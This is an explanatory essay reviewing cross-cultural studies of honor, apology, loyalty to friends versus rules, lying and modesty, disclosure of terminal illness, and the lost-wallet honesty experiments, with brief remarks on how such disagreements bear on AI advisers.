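The label "honor culture" fits the Turkish, Lebanese and Egyptian samples best. It fits Spain and Italy poorly, since students there thought honor mattered about as much in their societies as British and American students did in theirs. The researchers found a similar pattern among 5,471 adults in 14 societies.

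Japanese and Korean students thought their societies valued face highly, but they didn't personally endorse it more than most other students did. Students in the Middle East and North Africa endorsed face most. Dignity followed the expected pattern more closely. The British and American samples scored highest and the East Asian samples lowest, both on personal endorsement and on how much they thought their societies valued it.

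People who care about one part of honor also don't always care about the others. Students rated how bad they would feel about damaging their family's reputation, losing authority in the family, violating sexual propriety or lacking integrity. Concern about family reputation and sexual propriety was high in East Asia as well as in the Middle East and North Africa, but personal concern about integrity did not differ measurably between cultures. People in all these places seem to agree that losing one's integrity is bad, and to disagree more about whether a relative's behavior should also bring shame.

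Much earlier research on honor focused on men and retaliation. Vignoles and colleagues scored women and men separately and found them very similar within each society, even though honor norms often emphasize strength for men and sexual purity for women. The samples exclude ethnic minorities, and the student study can't represent older or less educated people.

### Responses to wrongdoing in 57 societies

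People may also want to punish wrongs other than insults. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people about ten scenes, including someone singing in a library and someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated the behavior in each scene and four possible responses to it, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate).

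Two other scenes showed physical confrontation. A man attacks someone who insulted his mother, and a cartoon figure attacks someone who has used up a shared resource. The table gives the average rating of each response across countries and shows how ratings correlated with median income in the 50 countries with income figures.

| Response | Average rating | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|
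| Doing nothing | 2.67 | .45 |
| Confronting the person verbally | 2.61 | -.36 |
| Gossiping about the person | 2.40 | .58 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 | -.37 |
| Confronting the person physically | 1.80 | -.67 |

The ratings of physical confrontation aren't fully comparable with the others because they come from different scenes. Still, people in poorer countries clearly tended to find physical confrontation more acceptable, while people in richer countries were more accepting of gossip. That would make sense if people rely less on force where police and courts work well, but income is also related to gender equality and many other things that could explain the difference.

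People nearly everywhere agreed that worse behavior deserves a stronger response. The less appropriate they considered an act, the more they approved of verbal confrontation, gossip and usually avoidance, and the less they approved of doing nothing. But they disagreed about which response was best, rating verbal confrontation highest in 26 countries and doing nothing highest in the other 31. In those 31, gossip was usually the most acceptable punishment, although in Thailand it was avoidance.

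The study is weaker evidence about honor specifically. Countries that were more accepting of physical confrontation overall also tended to be more accepting of the attack over the shared resource, with a correlation of .87. Part of this correlation is automatic, because that scene is half of the overall measure, but it suggests that people who accept violence over an insulted mother may also accept it for reasons unrelated to honor. In the American surveys, by contrast, white Southern men were more approving of violence only in particular circumstances.

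Most participants were students in cities, judging imaginary and mostly minor offenses. Their answers have some connection to their behavior, since in countries where people approved more of a response, they also reported using it more, with correlations between .40 and .60.

*Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants judged rude people more immoral than British participants did, and exerted more social control over them. This suggests that people in face cultures don't just avoid conflict. It also fits the idea that others should protect the social order, even if the person insulted is supposed to show restraint.

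### Apology and forgiveness

People who agree that Victor should forgive Paul may still mean different things by "forgive". Victor might stop resenting Paul but never work with him again, or he might work with Paul as before while still resenting him. Some psychologists expect people in individualist societies, who put more weight on personal goals, to think of forgiveness mainly as an inner change, and people in collectivist societies, who put more weight on obligations to their group, to think of it mainly as a repaired relationship.

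This seems plausible, since someone who will see the offender at every family gathering needs to get along with him. But the large cross-national studies of honor measured apologies and didn't ask people what forgiveness means, so they provide only indirect evidence.

The two conceptions of forgiveness also have different implications for punishment. If forgiveness is an inner change, Victor can forgive Paul and still want the company to discipline him, because the rule against false accusations protects everyone. If forgiveness means restoring the relationship, punishment might make that harder, or Victor might need to see Paul punished before they can work together again.

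An apology could make punishment unnecessary. The book chapter *Apologies* explains that honor leads people to demand an apology, and that receiving one helps put the offense right. It adds that countries accept flawed apologies that friends would never tolerate, because honor and face matter more between countries and feelings matter less. Similarly, a grudging apology in front of the whole staff might restore Victor's reputation without persuading him that Paul is sorry. That may be enough if Victor mainly cares about his reputation, but it gives him little reason to stop resenting Paul.

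A person may worry that an apology will make them look weak. Kirchner-Häusler, Uskul and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Honour Culture and Image Concerns in Impeding Apologies*, describe an earlier study in which Turkish participants were more reluctant than people from the eastern United States to apologize in imaginary situations. To see whether this pattern held more widely, they surveyed 5,471 adults in 14 societies. They asked participants about their reluctance to apologize, their past apologies and how they thought apologizing or refusing to apologize would affect their image.

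People in groups that endorsed honor more strongly were more worried about how apologizing, relative to refusing, would make them look. People with these worries were more reluctant to apologize and had apologized less in the past. But the groups that endorsed honor more strongly weren't more reluctant to apologize overall, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before the study.

Both results can be true if honor also gives people reasons to apologize. Suppose fear of looking weak prevents 10 apologies out of 100, while the wish to be an honest person who admits mistakes produces 10 more. The total stays the same, although honor has changed 20 decisions. Kirchner-Häusler, Uskul and colleagues (2025), in *The role of apology beliefs for apology tendencies across cultures*, likewise describe apologies as an ambiguous fit with honor's concerns for morality and strength. Some people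 who value honor may therefore see an apology as a humiliation, and others as what an honorable person does.

### Are the types just stereotypes?

One objection is that "honor culture" is a stereotype, since people's values vary more within countries than between them. The results for Spain and Italy strengthen this objection, because researchers had often used Spaniards as examples of an honor culture. An earlier comparison of Dutch and Spanish students, which Vignoles and colleagues describe, found that the two groups differed in concern for family reputation but not significantly in concern for moral integrity or "masculine honor."

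Leung and Cohen reply that a theory of culture should include these individual differences. They argue that endorsing or rejecting a culture's ideals means something different in each culture. In two experiments with participants from honor, dignity and face cultures, the type of person most likely to be helpful and honest in one culture was the least likely to be so in another. For example, people who approve of honor-related violence might tend to have integrity where honor is linked to keeping one's word, and to lack it elsewhere. Ranking countries by how much they value honor would not show this pattern.

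Culture can also influence people through what they think others expect. A man who considers an insult trivial may still retaliate if he thinks his neighbors will otherwise despise him. Vignoles and colleagues found some evidence that such expectations matter when they studied differences in how people think about themselves and others, such as how large they draw themselves compared with their friends. How much people thought their society valued honor explained several of these differences, while their own values did not.

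This reply is fairly convincing, but it doesn't make the types accurate descriptions of individuals. People can also be wrong about what their neighbors think. If everyone in a town privately considers retaliation foolish but believes that everyone else admires it, men may keep fighting over insults to win their neighbors' admiration.

An AI system advising Victor should therefore ask who was at the meeting and what he thinks they would conclude from his silence. He might answer that he doesn't care about the insult but that his colleagues will think he is weak. The system would then have to decide whether to help him meet a standard he doesn't share.

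## Surveys of what people owe to family, friends and strangers

Paul's false accusation against Victor is easy to condemn, but people disagree much more about lying to protect a friend. Suppose a close friend is driving you through a 20-mile-an-hour zone at 35 or more when he hits a pedestrian. Nobody else saw the accident. His lawyer says he may avoid serious trouble if you swear in court that he was driving at 20. What right does he have to expect this of you, and what would you do?

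The dilemma comes from a 1951 study by the sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby, which Stouffer reprinted in *An Empirical Study of Technical Problems in Analysis of Role Obligations*. They distinguished universalistic obligations, which a person has toward anyone, from particularistic ones, which a person has only toward those with whom they have a special relationship, such as relatives or friends. They gave 648 students at Harvard and Radcliffe the car story and three others. In the other three, a drama critic's friend has put his savings into a bad play, a doctor examines a friend for an insurance company, and a friend will be ruined unless someone tells him about a secret board decision.

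*Applied Latent Class Analysis* (Hagenaars and McCutcheon, 2002) reproduces the answers of 216 students who chose between following a general rule and favoring a friend in four situations. Most of them, 71 percent, chose the rule in some situations and the friend in others. Only 42 chose the rule every time, and 20 chose the friend every time. In one situation 171 students chose the rule, but in another only 67 did.

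Still, the students did lean toward either rules or friends. Stouffer and Toby also asked whether they would give a friend a passing grade on a failing exam. Of the students who had favored rules most strongly in the four stories, 7 percent said they would, compared with 49 percent of those who had favored friends most strongly.

### Managers in 31 countries

In *Riding the Waves of Culture*, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner (1997) presented the car story to employees of international companies. They call a preference for rules over relationships "universalism", and they counted people as universalist if they said that the friend had no right to the false testimony, or that he had some right but they wouldn't testify falsely. In their version of Stouffer and Toby's story about a bad play, a journalist has to review a bad restaurant in which a friend has invested all her savings. The table shows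 the percentage who chose the rule in each case.

| Country | Car accident | Restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 |
| United States | 93 | 66 |
| United Kingdom | 91 | 58 |
| Germany | 87 | 61 |
| Poland | 74 | 43 |
| France | 73 | 63 |
| Nigeria | 73 | 60 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 |
| India | 54 | 48 |
| China | 47 | 50 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 |

Venezuela had the lowest figure for the car accident, at 32 percent. The differences between countries varied greatly by case. Americans and Chinese were 46 points apart on the accident but only 16 on the restaurant. The French were less strict than the British about testimony but slightly stricter about reviews. In the insurance story, Japanese and Indonesian respondents became strongly universalist, perhaps because they saw it as a choice between loyalty to their company and loyalty to one person outside it.

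Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner connect universalism with Protestantism, in which believers obey God's written laws without a priest who can make allowances for them. This explanation doesn't fit Ireland well, since the country is mostly Catholic and 92 percent of respondents there chose the rule in the accident dilemma.

About three-quarters of the 30,000 people in the database were managers and the rest were office staff, so the figures can't represent whole countries. The scoring is also rough, because a passenger who thinks his friend has some right to help, but who would rather say nothing than lie, counts as a universalist.

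### When the pedestrian is badly hurt

In their workshops, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner repeatedly found that people drew opposite conclusions when the pedestrian's injuries were serious. People who put the law first felt less obliged to help their friend, because the injuries showed why the law mattered. People who put friendship first felt more obliged, because their friend was in worse trouble. In one workshop, a British woman said she couldn't answer without knowing the pedestrian's condition. A French airline employee agreed that this was essential, and said that if the pedestrian was very seriously hurt or dead, the friend would have an absolute right to support. This amazed the British woman, who thought serious injuries would weaken the friend's claim to support.

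This is only anecdotal evidence, and most of the French respondents in the survey chose the rule. But it suggests that learning more facts can make a moral disagreement worse. Two people who agree that an injury matters may disagree more when they learn how bad it is.

Each side also tends to think the other is corrupt. Universalists distrust people who will always help their friends, and particularists distrust people who wouldn't even help a friend. Both can appeal to care and integrity. A passenger who tells the truth keeps his oath and shows concern for the pedestrian, while a passenger who lies stands by his friend at some risk to himself. The two sides disagree mainly about whose claim counts more.

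An AI system told to be caring and act with integrity could therefore defend either answer. If the passenger asked for help preparing the false testimony, the system would also have to decide whether assisting a user creates anything like a friend's obligation.

### Dividing $1,000 between an insider and a stranger

A person can also be impartial by giving friends no more than strangers. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured this in *Universalism* among 63,788 people in 60 countries. Gallup interviewed representative samples, nearly all by phone, in 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, and had to divide all of it between an insider, such as a friend, and a random stranger from the same country with the same standard of living as the insider. Neither recipient had worked for the money or won it in a lottery,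 unlike the workers in the 60-country experiment on fairness.

Each respondent answered questions about two of five insiders: a relative, a friend, a neighbor, someone of the same religion and someone of the same ethnic background. In the last question, they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

The researchers interpret the answers with a simple model in which a person gives weight *a* to the insider's welfare and weight *b* to the stranger's. If each extra dollar is worth less to people the more they already have, then under one standard assumption about how quickly its value falls, the stranger should get *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the money. Someone who cares three times as much about a friend as about a stranger would give the stranger a quarter, or $250. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so an equal split is a sign of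 impartiality but not necessarily of generosity. Someone who cared very little about either person would still split the money equally if she gave them the same weight.

On average, respondents gave about 37 percent of the money to the more distant person. Country averages ranged from around 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. About 26 percent of people split the money equally every time, while 17 percent gave the more distant person no more than a fifth of it overall. Differences between countries accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation in individual answers, though some of the remaining variation may be measurement error.

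People in different countries mostly agreed about how to rank insiders. In 55 of the 60 countries they favored relatives most, and in 42 they favored friends second most. They disagreed more about how much to favor insiders.

People may favor their family while thinking it wrong to do so. Cappelen and colleagues tested for this by asking a random half of the respondents what they would do if they did what was morally right. Insiders received 63.4 percent of the money in the ordinary version and only 0.6 percentage points less in the moral version. Telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no detectable difference. Most people who favored insiders therefore seem to have considered it right, and not because they thought insiders were better people. They disagree with those who split the money equally about what a decent person owes to others.

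The money in these questions was imaginary, but people's answers were somewhat related to their behavior. People who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to insiders. An earlier American study also found that answers to similar questions correlated strongly with choices about real money.

In 11 percent of the decisions, however, people gave the insider less than the stranger. In these cases, people who gave strangers more were less likely to have helped a stranger recently. The researchers concluded that many respondents or interviewers had swapped the two amounts, and they reversed the answers of the 6.8 percent of respondents who showed this pattern most clearly. Without this correction, one result about democracy changes, but most of the others barely do.

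### Kinship, religion, farming and democracy

People in richer countries tended to give slightly less equally, with a correlation of -.24 between national income and the share given to the more distant person. This pattern comes entirely from choices between people in the same country, since national income had almost no relation to how people treated foreigners. It also partly reflects relatively equal giving in many sub-Saharan African countries.

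Several theories might explain why countries differ. One is that people learn to favor relatives where they depend on extended families for work and trade. Some researchers add that the Western Church weakened these family networks, which would partly explain why people in Christian countries give more equally. Irrigation may matter too, because farmers who share canals need to cooperate more closely with their neighbors than farmers who rely on rain. Democracy might also encourage equal giving, because citizens who choose leaders together may come to see one another as equals.

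The table shows how each factor correlated with the share that people gave to the more distant person.

| Feature of the country | Correlation | Correlation after allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tight extended families among people's ancestors | -.18 | -.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | -.32 | -.44 |
| Christian share of the population | .45 | .55 |
| Irrigation among people's ancestors | -.33 | -.38 |
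| Democracy | .22 | .42 |

All five correlations go in the direction the theories predict. But they are weak evidence of causation, because countries with different family systems also differ in religion, farming and much else. The evidence for ancestral families depends especially on the adjustment for income, since chance could easily produce a correlation of -.18 in a sample this size.

The researchers tested the link with democracy more carefully by comparing people of different ages within countries. Young people have spent more of their lives under democracy than old people have where it arrived recently, and less where it collapsed. People gave 0.38 percentage points more to the distant person for each extra point of lifetime democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who had lived entirely at the top of the scale would therefore give only about 4 percentage points more than someone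 who had lived entirely at the bottom.

They also compared 2,741 migrants who lived in the same countries but came from different ones. Migrants from more democratic countries gave more to strangers in their new country, but not measurably more to foreigners.

This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, but Cappelen and colleagues rightly call it tentative. The result for age groups isn't statistically significant without the reversed answers, and they hadn't preregistered that analysis. Migrants may also differ from the people who stayed behind.

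### Three meanings of universalism

According to a well-known theory in cultural psychology, people in rich Western countries are unusually universalist. The answers about the car accident seem to support this theory, since 97 percent of respondents in Switzerland refused to back their friend, compared with 32 percent in Venezuela. But Venezuelans gave the more distant person a larger share of the $1,000 than the Swiss did, which seems to contradict it.

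One reason is that researchers use the same word for different things.

| Who uses the word | What it means | What a universalist would do |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Concern for all people and for nature | Rate equality and social justice as very important |
| Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner | Putting rules before relationships | Refuse to lie under oath for a friend |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Giving equal weight to insiders and strangers | Split the $1,000 equally |

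A woman could refuse to lie for her friend and still give him $900 of the $1,000, since favoring him with the money breaks no rule. Another could split the money equally but lie in court because she thinks the punishment would be too harsh. Americans' results differ considerably across the three measures. Students ranked Schwartz's universalism unusually low, employees were among the strictest about testimony, and the public was in the top third of countries for equal giving. An AI developer who read only that Americans are or aren't universalist would not know what to expect from them.

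The samples differ too, since Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner surveyed company employees in the 1980s and 1990s, while Cappelen and colleagues surveyed the general public decades later. The choice of countries also makes the conflict look larger. Across the 24 countries in both sets of results, the rankings agree moderately, with a rank correlation of about .4. But Nigeria is the only sub-Saharan country with a figure for the car accident, while Cappelen and colleagues included 11 countries from the region, among them several of the most equal givers.

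The link between equal giving and political views also varies by country. In rich Western countries, people who gave more equally were more likely to support redistribution, immigration and help for the poor abroad. In poorer countries, these links were mostly weak or absent. People who agree about how to treat strangers may therefore still disagree about what governments should do for them.

### The father who stole a sheep

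Confucius discussed a conflict between family and law about 2,500 years ago, in *Analects* 13.18. The governor of She proudly tells him about an upright man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that upright people in his village are different, because fathers and sons there conceal each other's misconduct. He adds, "Uprightness is to be found in this" (translation from the Chinese–English edition *《论语》(三)中·英对照版*).

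*Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep* (Huang, 2017) translates the verb as "does not disclose" instead of "conceals." The difference matters because keeping quiet about a theft is much less serious than hiding the sheep. It is also less serious than making the false statement under oath that the driver's lawyer wants. A son who stayed silent but wouldn't lie might count as a universalist in the survey about the car accident.

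Chinese scholars have argued intensely about the passage since the early 2000s. Liu Qingping criticizes it as a source of corruption because it seems to put family above honesty and justice. Defenders such as Guo Qiyong reply that Confucius uses "upright" to mean true to the natural love between father and son. If so, Confucius and the governor mean partly different things by the word.

Other defenders compare love of family to the root of a tree and love of strangers to its branches. They argue that a tree can grow a new branch but can't survive without its root, so a son should protect the family first. According to Huang, critics reply that a diseased root needs treatment, which hiding the disease doesn't provide.

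Fan Zhongxin argues, more practically, that neither law nor morality should demand what most people can't do, such as testifying against a parent. But on that view, the son who did testify would deserve special praise for doing something so hard, and Confucius doesn't praise him.

Lao Siguang thinks that a single principle can require different actions in different situations. It is fair, for example, to ask a strong worker to move more stones than a weak one. Uprightness could similarly require a son to treat his father's theft differently from a stranger's. Huang agrees but points out that this doesn't explain why the son should report the stranger and protect his father, rather than the reverse.

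Huang argues that an upright person makes other people upright, so the son should persuade his father to correct the wrong. His father is more likely to listen if the son hasn't exposed him. Huang supports this with other passages in which Confucius says that obeying one's parents isn't enough, and that a father whose child challenges him will avoid acting improperly. On this reading, Confucius and the governor both want people to put wrongs right but disagree about whether public testimony or private persuasion works better.

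Huang's reading makes the passage easier to reconcile with justice, although the owner still goes without the sheep until the son persuades his father. The passage doesn't mention persuasion, so Huang has to rely on other texts for that idea. His reading also depends on a claim about how fathers behave, which may be true of only some of them.

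## Studies of honesty when the truth would embarrass or hurt

Researchers who study honesty have to ask separately whether a statement is a lie, whether that lie is wrong, and whether it is dishonest to say nothing, because people in two cultures may agree about one of these and disagree about another. A son who keeps quiet about a sheep his father stole says nothing false, so he is dishonest only if honesty required him to speak. If he tells the owner that his father was at home all night, he has said something false, but people can still disagree about whether he did wrong.

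### Lies about good deeds

Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997), in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, compared children aged 7, 9 and 11 using stories like that of a girl who tidies the classroom during recess and, when her teacher asks who did it, says it wasn't her. The Chinese sample had 120 children, 40 of each age, according to tutor2u's *Lee et al. (1997)* (2021), a set of notes for psychology students. In two of the four stories a child did something good on purpose, and in the other two a child did something bad. When a teacher asked who was responsible, the child either lied or told the truth. Participants then rated the deed and the answer on a seven-point scale from very, very good to very, very naughty.

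Children in Canada and China approved of admitting a bad deed and disapproved of denying it, but they differed over good deeds. Canadian children thought it was good to admit having tidied the classroom and naughty to deny it. Chinese children rated the admission less favorably and the denial more favorably than the Canadians did.

The researchers later repeated the comparison and added children from Taiwan. Most children in both cultures called the false denial a lie, so they agreed about what the girl had done. But in Taiwan and mainland China, older children approved of lying about one's own good deeds more than younger children did, while Canadian children disapproved at every age. Taiwan's political and school systems are very different from the mainland's, so the mainland's system alone is less likely to explain the Chinese results. The researchers attribute these results to children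 gradually learning that they should be modest about helping others.

In *Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling* (2001), Fu, Lee and colleagues found that Canadian adults classified falsely denying a good deed as a lie, but Chinese adults did not. Unlike the children, who had disagreed about whether the lie was wrong, the adults disagreed about whether it was a lie.

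This difference may be smaller than it seems. The word "lie" usually condemns a statement as well as describing it, so a Chinese adult who thinks the girl behaved well may avoid the word even though they know that what she said was false. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving people more than two labels. *Development of Cultural Perspectives on Verbal Deception in Competitive Contexts* compared 180 Euro-Canadian and 180 Han Chinese children aged 8 to 16, and let them classify a statement as a lie, the truth or something else.

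A single rating from good to naughty can also hide mixed feelings. Someone might like the girl for being modest but be a little less likely to believe her next time. Ma and colleagues (*When Honesty Meets Modesty*, 2026) therefore asked Chinese children aged 5 to 11 and adults several questions about people who lied or told the truth about their achievements. Participants judged how warm and how competent each person was, and said whom they would rather spend time with and whom they would rather learn from.

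Japanese schools treat telling the truth and not telling lies as essential moral values for children, according to *Children's Motives for Admitting to Prosocial Behavior*, so the girl's case does not show that honesty matters little in East Asia. A person can sincerely value honesty and still make an exception for false modesty, much as many Americans make one when a friend asks whether they like a present.

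### Lies for the group and lies out of politeness

In 2007, Fu, Lee and others published another set of experiments with Chinese and Canadian children aged 7, 9 and 11. In some of the stories they used, a lie would help a group, such as a class, but harm one child, and in others it would do the opposite. Some participants said what they would do in the character's place, and others judged what the character said.

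Most children in both countries again identified the lies as lies. But Chinese children tended to choose the lie that helped the group at one child's expense, and they judged it less harshly than a lie that helped one child at the group's expense. Canadian children showed the reverse pattern. The two groups disagreed about whose interests could justify a lie, so neither was simply more tolerant of lying. Their disagreement resembles the one over whether to testify for a friend.

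All these studies measured judgments of characters in stories. *Cultural Differences in Children's White Lie-Telling Behaviour* tested whether Anglo Canadian, Chinese Canadian and Russian Canadian children aged 4 and 5 would tell a polite lie themselves. In one of the two tasks, the Reverse Rouge Task, an adult typically has an obvious mark on their face and asks the child whether they look all right. Cultural background did not affect how often the children lied, although the researchers had expected it to.

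This result is compatible with the earlier findings. The children were younger than those in the modesty studies, where the cultural difference grew with age, and all of them were growing up in Canada. The lie was also of a different kind, told to spare an adult's feelings rather than to be modest. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a cultural difference in how children judge one kind of lie will appear in how they behave with another.

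### Falsehood without an intention to deceive

Most English speakers would say that a lie requires an intention to deceive, or at least a belief that the statement is false. Suppose a man tells his neighbor that the bus leaves at nine, not knowing that the company changed the timetable that morning. If the neighbor misses her bus, she may be annoyed, but she would be unfair to call him a liar.

The Mopan Maya of eastern Central America have a stricter view. *On trying and lying* (Danziger, 2010) reports that they understand speech without reference to what the speaker intends. They call a falsehood a lie, and blame the speaker for it, whether or not he knew it was false, so by their standard the man lied about the bus.

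Danziger presents this as a challenge to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that conversation depends on shared expectations, including that speakers try to say what is true. Grice's expectation makes honesty a matter of effort and intention, which the Mopan standard leaves out. That standard resembles the legal rule that a shop can be liable for selling spoiled food even if nobody there knew it was spoiled. A community might reasonably want people to say only what they can vouch for, even if this seems harsh. The study describes how the Mopan classify false statements and assign blame for them, but some Mopan may still be more forgiving of an honest mistake than of a deliberate fraud.

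The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea depart from Grice in almost the opposite direction. Senft (2008), in *The case: The Trobriand Islanders vs H.P. Grice*, explains that speakers of their language, Kilivila, distinguish several varieties of speech. The name of the ordinary variety, *biga sopa*, means roughly joking or lying speech, or speech that the speaker doesn't vouch for. Listeners who know this are presumably deceived less by a false remark than listeners who expect the truth.

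An English speaker, a Mopan speaker and a Trobriand Islander could therefore all say that lying is bad but still disagree about whether the man at the bus stop had lied. This matters for AI systems, which often make false statements without any clear intention to deceive. On the Mopan view every such error would be a lie, while on the usual English view most would be mistakes.

### Silence about a terminal illness

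A doctor can withhold the news that a patient is dying without saying anything false. In 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a patient should be told that she has cancer that has spread. Among Korean Americans, 47 percent said yes, compared with 65 percent of Mexican Americans, 87 percent of European Americans and 88 percent of African Americans.

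Support for telling a patient that her illness would kill her was lower in every group, ranging from 35 percent of Korean Americans to 69 percent of European Americans. Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were also more likely to think that the family, rather than the patient, should make the decisions about life support.

Someone who wants the doctor to keep quiet may think that silence isn't dishonest, because the family knows and can act for the patient. She may instead think that it is dishonest but kinder than taking away a dying woman's hope. Or she may believe that bad news makes patients die sooner, in which case medical evidence could change her mind. Readers can't tell from the percentages which of these reasons people had. People within each group also disagreed. Korean Americans, for example, were almost evenly divided about disclosing the diagnosis.

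These figures are also three decades old and come from elderly people, and opinion can reverse within a generation. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, 90 percent of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but in a 1979 survey at a hospital in Rochester, New York, 97 percent preferred to tell them. American doctors presumably valued honesty and kindness in both periods. By 1979, treatment had improved and patients had more say in their care, so doctors may have come to think that the same values required telling them. Japanese doctors also used to conceal a cancer diagnosis from the patient in most cases, and now usually disclose it.

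One practical solution is to ask patients, before any tests, how much they want to know and whether someone else should hear the results first. A patient who chooses not to know hasn't been deceived. An AI system that explains test results could ask the same questions, but it would have to ask early, because asking only when the news is bad would reveal that it is bad.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

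An employee who puts a lost wallet in a drawer and waits for its owner also says nothing false. Whether he has been honest depends on what he was supposed to do, and Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had to decide this before they could measure honesty in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would take a wallet to the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, say he had found it in the street, ask the employee to take care of it, and leave.

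The wallets were transparent card cases. Each contained a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address, and some also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local money. The researchers measured honesty by whether someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

On average, employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and employees reported 72 percent of them. People surveyed in these three countries said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Employees in almost every country behaved as if doing nothing was worse when the wallet contained money, which is unusually consistent agreement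 about how to apply a value.

But the overall rates varied greatly, from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland, according to Scientific American. Many people read this as a ranking of countries by honesty, and many in China were offended.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China because they doubted that emails were the right thing to count. They used similar wallets in ten cities but added hidden observers and went back to collect the wallets. *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), a sympathetic report in the state newspaper China Daily, states that only 27.4 percent of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets.

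Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China...*, instead changed how a finder could contact the owner. They put a QR code for WeChat, the messaging app most people in China use every day, on 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. The table compares the results of the three experiments.

| Experiment in China | What counted as honest | Share of wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Emailing the owner | 14% |
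| Yang and colleagues | Emailing the owner | 27.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Still having the wallet when someone came for it | 77.8% |
| Hung and colleagues | Contacting the owner through WeChat | 59.3% |

The two figures from Yang and colleagues are the most useful to compare because they come from the same employees and the same wallets. The other rows differ in more than the measure. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with the earlier one because they used different kinds of places and put no money in the wallets, some of which carried messages encouraging their return. Yang and colleagues describe their email rate as similar to the original one, although theirs is about twice as high.

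### Why an employee might not send an email

One reason is habit. Participants in China told Hung and colleagues that they would be much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their own belongings, with average ratings of 5.1 and 3.6 out of 7. An employee who never emails strangers may not think to email the owner of a lost wallet.

Another is suspicion. Hung and colleagues noticed people in online discussions worrying that the "owner" might accuse the finder of stealing a large sum from the wallet. In an online experiment, 1,052 participants were more suspicious of a scam when the wallet contained no money than when it contained a lot. A message assuring people that the wallet was not a scam made them less willing to report it, perhaps because the message reminded them of the danger. These employees may share a Swiss clerk's view of what an honest person owes the owner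 but doubt that the owner is real.

People may also think honesty requires less. *China Derangement Syndrome*, an opinion article by Whitfeld that defends China's reputation, cites a national survey by Yang and colleagues in which 85 percent of respondents considered keeping the wallet safe part of civic honesty, compared with 62 percent for contacting the owner. Only 39 percent of the employees in the experiment said that failing to contact the owner was dishonest.

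That 39 percent is hard to interpret. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn point out in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that the interviewers had already revealed the purpose of the study, and that between 25 and 30 percent of the employees didn't answer. Employees who hadn't sent an email also had an obvious motive to say that none was necessary.

### The original authors' reply

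Three of the four original authors replied in the journal that published the Chinese study. They conceded that using a single measure may limit how far conclusions apply across cultures, according to another China Daily report. But they denied that Yang and colleagues had explained the difference between the measures.

Yang and colleagues had argued that people who find a lost wallet tend to keep it safe in collectivist cultures and to contact the owner in individualist ones. As evidence, they reported that employees in more collectivist provinces returned more wallets. One of their measures of collectivism was the share of a province's farmland used for rice, because growing rice requires neighbors to cooperate.

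But their statistical model also gave each city its own baseline, so it couldn't isolate the effect of rice. Suppose employees in Nanjing return 10 percent more wallets than employees in Beijing, and the province around Nanjing grows more rice. Nanjing's baseline already accounts for the whole difference, so there is no way to tell whether any of it is due to rice. When Tannenbaum and colleagues changed which city the model used for comparison, which should have made no difference, the estimated effect of rice went from clearly positive to clearly negative. When they removed the city baselines, the estimate fell to about a fifth of its original size and was too small to distinguish from chance. They then found no statistically significant effect of collectivism in any of 4,400 versions of the analysis.

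Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.*, answered that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, and that a small study couldn't rule out a real effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS*, considers the first point wrong, because every wallet in a city has the same provincial score. He accepts the second but says a small study with no clear result can't "reveal" a cultural difference, though the original paper said it did.

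Tannenbaum and colleagues also defended using emails to measure honesty. In the Chinese data, employees who emailed the owner returned the wallet with nothing missing 88 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who didn't, so emailing is a sign of honesty in China too. But the 64 percent can equally support the case against using emails. Out of every 100 employees, about 73 sent no email, and about 47 of those still returned everything. The original experiment would have counted all 47 as failing to act honestly.

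The statistical error undermines the explanation based on collectivism, but the recovery rate doesn't depend on that analysis. Most of the Chinese employees who sent no email had not stolen the wallet.

### How much of the ranking depends on the measure

Japan shows the problem even more clearly, although it isn't in the ranking. Whitfeld quotes Tannenbaum as saying that the team had planned to include the country but found in early tests that people took the wallets to a nearby police booth instead of contacting the owner. The researchers couldn't tell which wallet had come from where, so they left Japan out. If they had counted only emails, people who handed a wallet in to the police would have looked dishonest.

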